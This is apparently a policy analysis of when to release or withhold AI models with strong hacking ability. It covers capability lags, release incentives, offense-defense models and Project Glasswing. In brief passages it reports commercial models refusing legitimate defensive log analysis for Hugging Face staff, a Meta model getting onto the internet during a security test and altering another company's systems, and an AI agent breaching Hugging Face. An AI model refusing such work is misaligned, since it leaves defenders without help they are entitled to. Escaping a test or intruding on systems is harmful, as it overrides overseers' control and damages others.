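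An average lag cannot predict how long others will take to reach a new level of ability, because it covers only levels that open models have already reached. For a higher level, we know only that the lag will be longer than the time that has already passed. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, about three months after Mythos Preview, it could not complete any exploits on ExploitBench. The lag for that ability was therefore at least about three months, with no known upper limit. Ordinary improvements might close this gap as they had earlier ones, or the closed models might depend on a method that nobody else had found.

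Even a steady lag can hide a growing difference in ability. Suppose that the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every h months. A model that is L months behind can then complete tasks that are shorter by a factor of

2^(L/h).

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete had been doubling at least every eight months. If it doubles every eight months, a model six months behind the leader can complete tasks about 60% as long as the leader can. If it doubles every four months, that figure falls to about 35%.

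Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, three weeks after the Kimi K3 results, and this gave an early test of how long that jump would last. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had let the model practise in controlled environments to train it specifically to find security flaws.

Several groups then measured how close GLM-5.3 had come. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's own scores. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tests whether the model could build exploits without human help. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Irregular. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* uses an Epoch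 AI index of hacking ability.

| Test | Source | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | ChinaTechNews | 84.5% | 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, released in June |
| ExploitBench | ChinaTechNews | 54.4% | About 76% for the leading American models in July |
| Building complete exploits | Fasano and colleagues | Strong | Mythos Preview was also strong, in April |
| 13 multi-stage attacks | AsiaOne | Completed three at least once | The leading models were still ahead |
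| Epoch AI's hacking index | Barry | Best open-weight model | The best closed models had reached this level 6–7 months earlier |

GLM-5.3 was about two months behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym alone. On ExploitBench it still trailed the leading models, though it more than doubled its predecessor's score within about two months. Z.ai had reason to make GLM-5.3 look impressive because it was promoting the model, and Anthropic had reason to make it look alarming because it competes with Z.ai. But CAISI, which has neither interest, also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

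A later comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), used harder ranges with stronger security. It found the two models about equal on three of these ranges, though neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four and five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the lag was broadly unchanged.

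Open models therefore matched the advance of spring 2026 about as quickly as they had matched ordinary progress. This is only one case, and a future advance could take much longer to match if it needs far more computing power or depends on a method that stays secret.

Most of these lags end when a developer releases a comparable open model, but fewer people can run such a model on their own machines. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), which is far too many for an ordinary home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. Someone willing to rent a server can use the larger open model without waiting for a smaller one.

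### What sets the lag?

Limited computing power can hold others back, though a follower may need much less of it than the leader did. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argues that Chinese developers lack the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed to compete with the best American models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as many, for Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later. The two models scored 150.0 and 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within the margin of error.

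Training methods improve, so the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a developer with 1/k of the leader's computing power will reach the leader's level after

t = ln k / ln r years.

With k = 11 and a yearly improvement of r = 3, the wait would be about 2.2 years, but Moonshot needed less than six months. Although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and benchmarks may overstate Kimi K2.5's capabilities, the size of the discrepancy suggests that followers benefit from more than the general fall in costs.

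Published methods are one such benefit, as the rival versions of GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3 showed, and distillation can save further work.

A follower also learns from the fact that the leader's model exists. Before April 2026, a company trying to build an AI that could write complete exploits risked spending a fortune on something impossible. Once Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, every rival knew that it was possible and could justify spending more on it. A developer can hardly hide that such a model is possible while selling it or warning the public about it, and secrecy would deprive defenders of that warning.

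When engineers who helped train a leading model change jobs, they take with them knowledge of which approaches worked and which wasted months. Nobody seems to have measured how much time other developers save by hiring them, or by knowing that a goal is achievable, so any estimate of either effect is a guess.

A developer that withholds its weights has little influence over most of these causes. It can publish less about its methods and make distillation harder, but it cannot stop chips from improving or rivals from developing their own ideas.

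### One release is enough

Ability alone does not make a model public, because somebody also has to decide to publish the weights. Let aᵢ be the date on which developer i builds a model with some dangerous ability, and wᵢ the time for which it then withholds the weights. Ignoring leaks and theft, anyone can download such a model from the date

T = min(aᵢ + wᵢ),

the earliest publication date among all the developers. Suppose that three developers reach the ability in April, August and October. The first withholds its weights for good, the second for two weeks, and the third not at all. The public gets the ability in August. If the second developer had also withheld its weights for good, the public would have had to wait until October. Its restraint would have gained about two months, and the first developer's restraint gained four.

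A developer that withholds a model's weights can delay misuse only until another developer publishes an equivalent. When many developers are close behind one another, a company that withholds weights gives up customers and prestige for a short delay. It may reasonably decide that publishing does little extra harm, because somebody else is about to publish anyway. If they all reason this way, dangerous weights are released early, even if every developer would prefer that nobody released them.

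The problem exists even when everyone has good intentions. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a version of it the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each take an action alone, and they honestly disagree about whether it is harmful, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include someone who has badly underestimated the harm.

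Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a recent example. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits, and that neither company has set an end date for this. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. After that, anyone who wanted a model with that level of ability could use GLM-5.3, whatever OpenAI and Anthropic required. The two companies' restrictions still limited access to their stronger models, because a release only undercuts other developers' restrictions up to the released model's level of ability.

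Developers can sometimes coordinate restraint without a government. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs did so over GPT-2, but the Brown University students' release was enough to undo the effect.

### Can governments solve it?

A government could require all developers within its borders to withhold dangerous weights, which would remove the competitive pressure to publish. The United States has considered this several times. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond what people can already do with other tools, and prepare to act if that risk grew.

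Once monitoring finds evidence of harm, nobody can recall weights that have been released. The lag between closed and open models makes this easier to manage, because officials can test closed models and get several months' warning of what open ones will probably be able to do. The warning is useful only if officials are willing to act on it before the open models are released.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered model weights for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights because the department judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one, because the department reasoned that nobody would bother to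 divert the weaker model. Publishing a more powerful model would therefore have lifted the controls on more closed models. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

The rule was meant to keep American companies' private weights from foreign rivals. It would not have solved the collective problem, because it let those companies publish their weights and gave the United States no power over what a Chinese developer published.

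The dispute returned in 2026, when the White House set up a voluntary programme to review the most capable models. The programme examines certain closed models for hacking risks but does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. Nvidia and the association were responding to suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation.

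MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but thinks they should undergo the same review as closed ones. He gives the example of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from review.

Critics reply that a review would be pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards by distilling or fine-tuning the model. This answer underrates the difference, since the provider of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close accounts. A better answer is that reviewers could remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them, since that is the version a misuser would have.

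The other objection is that a ban on models that fail would be unenforceable, because copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all within reach of American law. A ban would probably deter opportunistic misusers, but it would do much less against a criminal group with its own hardware or a friendly foreign host.

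MacCarthy concedes that facilities and companies outside American jurisdiction are the real weakness, and proposes cooperating with China on narrow, technical risks. China's position matters because its companies made all the open-weight models in AISI's 2026 comparisons. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, and its commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

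Like the American rule, the Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, so it would not affect GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. But it also promises a simplified licensing procedure for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might need approval before publishing a new model that falls under the controls. If so, officials could delay a release before the model became public. The commerce ministry also said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and it is unclear how often officials would refuse a licence. Even a strict Chinese policy would not be enough unless every other country whose developers can build such models adopted a similar one.

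## Does withholding delay attackers more than defenders?

Withholding a model helps defence if defenders get the model, or something as good, before attackers do, and use the time to protect people. It can also favour attackers, for example when a state hacking group steals or buys an equivalent while a small hospital waits for permission. The outcome depends on how quickly each group finds a substitute, which nobody has measured. But even when the most capable attackers lose little time, withholding may be worthwhile because it stops many less capable ones.

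### What decides whether publication helps attack or defence?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research reduces misuse and when it increases misuse. They set aside the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, and listed the factors that determine publication's effect on security.

| Factor | Publication helps attackers more if | Publication helps defenders more if |
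|---|---|---|
| Getting the knowledge anyway | Defenders would have found it themselves, but attackers would not | Attackers have it already, but defenders do not |
| Ability to apply it | Attackers can use it with little extra skill or money | Only defenders have the skill or money to use it |
| Transfer | Knowing how a defence works shows how to evade it | Knowing how an attack works shows how to stop it |
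| Work on defences | Few people respond to the warning | Many people start looking for a solution |
| Available solutions | No good defence exists | A small change removes the weakness |
| Spreading the solution | Millions of people must each make a costly change | One company can make the change for everyone |

Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who these people are depends on what a developer publishes. A new idea matters most to skilled groups that had almost reached it themselves. Code matters to people who could not have written it, and weights matter to people who could not have paid for the training.

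Shevlane and Dafoe argued for considering all potential wrongdoers, most of whom have far less talent and computing power than a state. They were replying to a point often made in favor of publication, that a hostile state could do the research itself. They also thought that the defenders against misuse sometimes needed a publication least. Facebook, for example, employed many AI researchers and could probably discover for itself how someone might use AI to abuse its platform.

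### Why software flaws were a poor guide

In 2019, several groups that released text generators borrowed their arguments from computer security debates about publishing software flaws. Grover's developers argued that attackers could easily build such a model anyway, and that defenders needed to study it. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped reproduce GPT-2, objected that OpenAI was withholding its model for several months, when the delay before publishing a software flaw was often about one month.

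Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments depended on facts specific to software. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and millions of computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the same flaw themselves, so secrecy gives little protection.

Other fields lack these advantages. Scientists have no vaccine for some viruses. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. A country that obtains a uranium centrifuge design can make material for a bomb, but the design does not help its neighbours build better bunkers.

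Attackers often use AI to exploit social habits, which are also hard to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who telephoned a company using an imitation of its chief executive's voice. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Software might detect the imitation, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team discarded every article that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on them.

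Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They wrote before models became good at hacking. The comparison with disclosing software flaws is now more apt, because defenders can patch most of the flaws that such a model finds. But releasing the model's weights, unlike announcing a flaw, gives everyone a way to find thousands of flaws without telling anyone which ones to repair. Defenders first have to run the model on their own software, so they may need much longer than the delay usually allowed for a single flaw.

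### Marginal risk

A release does little harm if it only lets people do what they could already do. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed six steps for judging open models by their marginal risk, and applied them to two kinds of misuse in early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who is behind it | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
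| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Attackers had long used automatic search tools | People used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| 3. Assess existing defences | Layers of security; rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Models tuned to depict a particular person had already harmed victims |
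| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against it | Defenders can use the models too, and know their own systems better | Hard, because many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State the assumptions | Better models will not greatly change the balance between attack and defence | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for making fake sexual images. The sixth step of their framework, stating uncertainties and assumptions, shows why the judgement about flaws may not last. Open models in 2026 can build working exploits and complete long simulated attacks, so better models may well have changed the balance between attackers and defenders.

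Studies of misuse often do not apply the full framework. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies and found that six skipped or only partly completed some of its steps. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare new models systematically with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

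The choice of comparison can also decide the answer. If a developer compares its model with the best one already public, the added risk may look small every time, even as it accumulates. If each of ten releases makes misusers 7% more effective than the one before, together they nearly double what misusers can do. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ignore whether someone else would soon publish the same work, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good question for a government or a group of developers that can act together. A developer acting alone still needs to know what its own restraint would achieve, and comparing its model with what is already public is better for that. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their marginal risk framework does not weigh a release's risks against its benefits, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has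 thought of.

### How quickly does each group find a substitute?

Commey adds time to the comparison. Suppose that sophisticated attackers and defenders find an adequate substitute for a withheld model at constant rates of S and D per year, so that their average waits are 1/S and 1/D years. The chance of still having no substitute after t years is then e^(−S × t) for attackers and e^(−D × t) for defenders, where e is about 2.718.

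An open release gives the model to everyone at once, so it makes a difference only to those who would otherwise still be waiting. If q is the model's usefulness to a group, the release adds

q × exp(−rate × t)

to that group's expected capability at time t. Suppose that S is 0.2, D is 1.5, and the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1). After one year, release has added 0.819 to the attackers' capability and 0.223 to the defenders'. Most defenders would have found a substitute by then anyway, so withholding mainly holds back the attackers.

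Under Commey's baseline assumptions, however, withholding delays defenders more than attackers. With S at 0.95 and D at 0.70, attackers wait about 12.6 months on average and defenders about 17. Release then adds 0.39 to the attackers' capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'. In general, withholding gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders, on average, if and only if S is greater than D.

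Greater access for defenders does not guarantee greater safety, because a model may be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey gives an example in which attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (S = 2, D = 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to attackers. Release then adds 0.677 to the attackers' capability and 0.607 to the defenders', even though withholding delays the defenders more.

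Withholding may delay defenders more than attackers in some cases, because attackers can use stolen accounts and ignore licences, while a hospital or a power company has to follow the law and its own purchasing rules. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that price, a lack of infrastructure or another state's export decision can cut a country's defenders off from the best models while its adversaries use them.

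Controls can also hinder defenders who already have access. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the work on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. This is only one case, and Commey notes that nobody knows how often such refusals happen or how long it takes to get an exception.

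However, many important defenders are large technology companies that can build a model or negotiate early access to one. The rates at which attackers and defenders get access may also be closer than they seem, because the same event often gives both groups access. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, attackers and defenders could download them on the same day. Commey's calculation leaves out such shared events because it treats the two groups' waits as independent.

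### Why opportunistic misuse can justify withholding

The rate S applies only to attackers with the means to look for a substitute. Opportunistic misusers may have almost no chance of finding one themselves, so their rate is close to zero and release adds nearly the full q to their capability, no matter how long it is delayed. Withholding can therefore prevent much misuse even if it barely delays a spy agency.

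In the simplest version of Commey's model, the yearly advantage of open release over controlled access comes to

B − M − P − H × ρ/(S + ρ).

B is the extra benefit to defenders and other legitimate users, and M is the extra opportunistic misuse. P is the permanent loss from being unable to recall the weights, expressed as a yearly amount. H is the yearly harm that sophisticated attackers could do with the model, and ρ is the discount rate for later effects. The faster these attackers find substitutes, the smaller the last term, because withholding prevents less of the harm they do.

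Suppose B is 50, M is 20, P is 10, H is 100 and ρ is 0.35, Commey's baseline. If S is 0.95, the last term is about 27 and release is worse than control by 7. Release becomes better once S exceeds 1.4, meaning attackers need less than about 8.6 months on average to get an equivalent model. If opportunistic misuse is worse and M is 45, B − M − P is −5, so control is better even if every sophisticated attacker already has an equivalent model.

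These numbers are invented, but they help to separate two arguments. If a hostile state already has an equivalent, the last term of the formula drops out. That does not show that release is safe, because it leaves out all other actors. Someone who favours release must also argue that its benefits outweigh the opportunistic misuse and permanent losses.

The number of opportunists who could use an AI model to commit a crime depends on the crime. It is large for fake sexual images, which take little skill to make. Few could attack a power grid today, because that requires much besides a model, including a way into the network. But the number may grow as models do more of the work.

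### When does a defender-first window work?

A developer can try to delay attackers without delaying defenders by giving selected defenders the model first and releasing it publicly later. Anthropic took the first step in April 2026, when it gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Defenders may also get a head start without anyone planning it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

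In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner favours making the most of "adaptation buffers", which Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes as the time between the first demonstration of an AI ability and its wide availability. Society could use this time to become more resilient, so that it would not have to rely on keeping the ability from bad actors permanently.

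Access does not protect anyone until defenders have used the model to find flaws, written patches and installed them. Commey calculates the chance that they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of m per year and the window lasts w years, the chance is

m/(m + S) × (1 − exp(−(m + S)w)).

The first part is the chance that defenders would win the race against attackers if the window never closed. The second part lowers that chance to account for the window closing.

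A long window can be almost useless. If defenders need two years on average (m = 0.5) and attackers need three months (S = 4), a one-year window has a 0.11 probability of working, and an endless window would do barely better, at one in nine.

A more hopeful illustration uses Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5, at which defenders need 4.8 months on average. It assumes that attackers need 5.5 months, the midpoint of AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. This is only an illustration, because the lag between releases is not the time attackers need to acquire a substitute. They might steal a model sooner, or might need longer to learn to use one that is already public.

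| Defenders' average deployment time | Length of window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 3 months | 0.37 |
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 0.48 |
| 4.8 months | 1 year | 0.53 |
| 2.4 months | 3 months | 0.58 |
| 2.4 months | 1 year | 0.70 |

Extending the window from six months to a year raises the chance of success by only 0.05, because by then attackers have often found a substitute. Deploying twice as fast helps much more. A three-month window with fast deployment is more likely to succeed than a one-year window with slow deployment.

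The formula describes one typical deployment, so the 53% chance of success is not the share of the world's computers that become safe. Protection also depends on which defenders take part. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests giving priority to security companies that can each protect hundreds of customers, and to defenders with few resources. These aims may conflict, because defenders with few resources are seldom the best able to use a new model quickly. Commey recommends ending the window based on results, such as tested patches and protected systems, because the date alone does not show whether anyone is safer.

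### A model that favours early access more strongly

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the same contest in more detail, as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch to the flaw it repairs. Each week, a side completes its current step with probability p, so a step takes 1/p weeks on average.

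When both sides have Mythos Preview, the defender needs on average

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

to ship a patch, and the attacker needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

to produce an exploit without using the patch. The attacker usually finishes first, even though the defender is at least as good at each step. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the probabilities fall to 0.22 and 0.14 and the exploit takes about 11.7 weeks. The defender then usually ships first, though users take up to nine more weeks to install the patch.

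Landolt and colleagues find that giving both attackers and defenders a better model does not help the defender much. In their simulations, replacing GPT-4o with Mythos Preview on both sides left the defender about as well off as before and made attacks more frequent. Giving the defender early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on which model replaced which. For Mythos Preview, the best early-access period was about 168 days, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release.

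Five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly probabilities from the models' test results. Landolt and colleagues also assume that the attacker stays one model behind until the developer ends the window. If attackers instead find a substitute after 5.5 months on average, as in the illustration above, they have about a 63% chance of finding one within the 168 days. The result supports early access when nobody else can soon build or steal an equivalent model, but it gives little indication of how long a developer can count on having no such rival.

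### Which policy is best?

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, open weights with built-in safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards from open weights, but in the baseline Commey assumes that the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse.

With the baseline assumptions, a defender-first window of 1.72 years comes out best, just ahead of open weights with safeguards. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, because the calculation allowed no window longer than two years and the best length was close to that limit. The ranking changes with the amount of opportunistic misuse:

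- When misuse is very low, open weights with few restrictions are best, since safeguards mostly get in the way of legitimate users.
- When it is moderate, open weights with safeguards are best, especially if sophisticated attackers find substitutes quickly.
- When it is higher, a defender-first window is best.
- When it is severe and sophisticated attackers find substitutes slowly, permanent controlled access is best.

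Commey then varied thirteen assumptions in 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges, it was best in 32.3%, nearly as often as open weights with safeguards (33.4%).

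The case for controlled access depended more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly sophisticated attackers could find substitutes. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell only from 25.3% in the quarter with the slowest substitution to 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. The assumed benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, also had a large effect. People may therefore disagree about whether to release a model because they value these benefits differently, even if they agree about how soon attackers will catch up.

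### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a developer would need to know to use the model for a real decision:

1. how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how long different defenders take to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them;
3. how long defenders take to turn access into working protection;
4. how many attackers a public release would add, and how much harm they would do;
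5. how much extra defensive work wider access would produce, and whether the model is more useful for attack or defence;
6. how often a provider's controls block legitimate defenders, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive records to themselves.

Project Glasswing has produced some evidence on the third of these. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) could observe when software makers published fixes, but not when users installed them. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* finds that new models have sped up finding flaws but not fixing them. If so, defenders may have the model for months and still have much of their software unpatched when attackers get an equivalent.

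Developers could easily collect some of the missing figures by recording when each partner received a model, when that partner shipped its first patches, how many of its users had installed them by the end of the window, and how often the model refused legitimate work. The number of opportunists a public release would add is much harder to estimate, because these people have not yet attempted an attack.

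## What happened when models with strong hacking ability were restricted in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The organisations found serious flaws much faster than people could fix them. A rival model of similar ability became publicly available three months later, and open-weight models caught up after roughly five to seven months. AI-assisted attacks rose that autumn, but the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses and on tools that did not depend on Mythos Preview.

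### What Anthropic withheld, and why

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Automated tests had run a faulty line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

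Anthropic attributed these results to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. Customers want the same skills for ordinary work, so Anthropic could not easily separate the harmful uses from the good ones, a problem Shevlane had described. It expected others to reach the same level soon, perhaps including some who would not use the ability safely. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers.

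Anthropic named 11 partners in its early-access programme, Project Glasswing: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners could use the model only as a hosted service, through Anthropic or a cloud company.

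Anthropic was more open with documentation. It published a 244-page model card, its first for a model that it was not offering commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But it withheld the details of most flaws until somebody had fixed them. In the meantime it published a hash of each description, which is a short code calculated from a longer text. If f is the description of a flaw, the code is

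h = H(f),

where H is a standard function that anyone can run but nobody can practically reverse. Once Anthropic publishes f, readers can calculate H(f) and compare it with h. A match proves that Anthropic had written exactly that description by the time it published the code. It doesn't prove that the flaw was serious.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

On 22 May, Anthropic reported in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of these flaws. The update did not include the total number of flaws the partners had fixed. The clearest example of repair came from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

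Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes a running count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded how many flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May and how many had patches. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November, which include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
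|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, but with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unpatched flaws nearly tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

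In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may not notice the fix. Others already had more reports than they could handle, and a few asked Anthropic to slow down.

By November, the first reason no longer applied to those early reports. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 61% of those 1,596 reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these may have been false alarms, because Anthropic sends many reports to maintainers without an independent check.

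Anthropic also wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If this average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the slowest cases. Checking the flaws also takes time. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of these had reached the maintainers.

Some of Anthropic's business customers patched flaws faster with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale. They patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Having people ready to make the repairs may therefore have mattered more than having the best model.

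An outside check raised doubts about the quality of the findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's records about five months after the launch. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. If the partners' total depends on similar ratings, many of those 10,000 flaws may be less serious than reported. Garrity also found that Anthropic's summary counted 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202, and that maintainers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

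However, the outside firms Anthropic engaged had confirmed by November that 94% of the flaws they reviewed were real. That figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers see no need to fix. Maintainers can be stricter. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and curl's developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted one as a security vulnerability.

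### Who had access, and who did not

Project Glasswing's first partners included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join, improving coverage of these industries. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, the 200 or so partners would make up one in 500 of that number.

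The project could protect many more people than its partners, because a software maker can repair a product for all its users. A small clinic that uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's work without having access to the model. But nobody else will repair software the clinic commissioned for itself, or a server its staff have set up badly. Smaller organisations also have fewer people to install patches. On 6 October Anthropic opened a broader programme that security teams could apply to join, with three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing partners into it.

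A group gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model, reportedly by using a contractor's access on the first day. The group also guessed where the model was located, with help from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. It reportedly still had access two weeks later. Its members did not use the model for cybersecurity purposes, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

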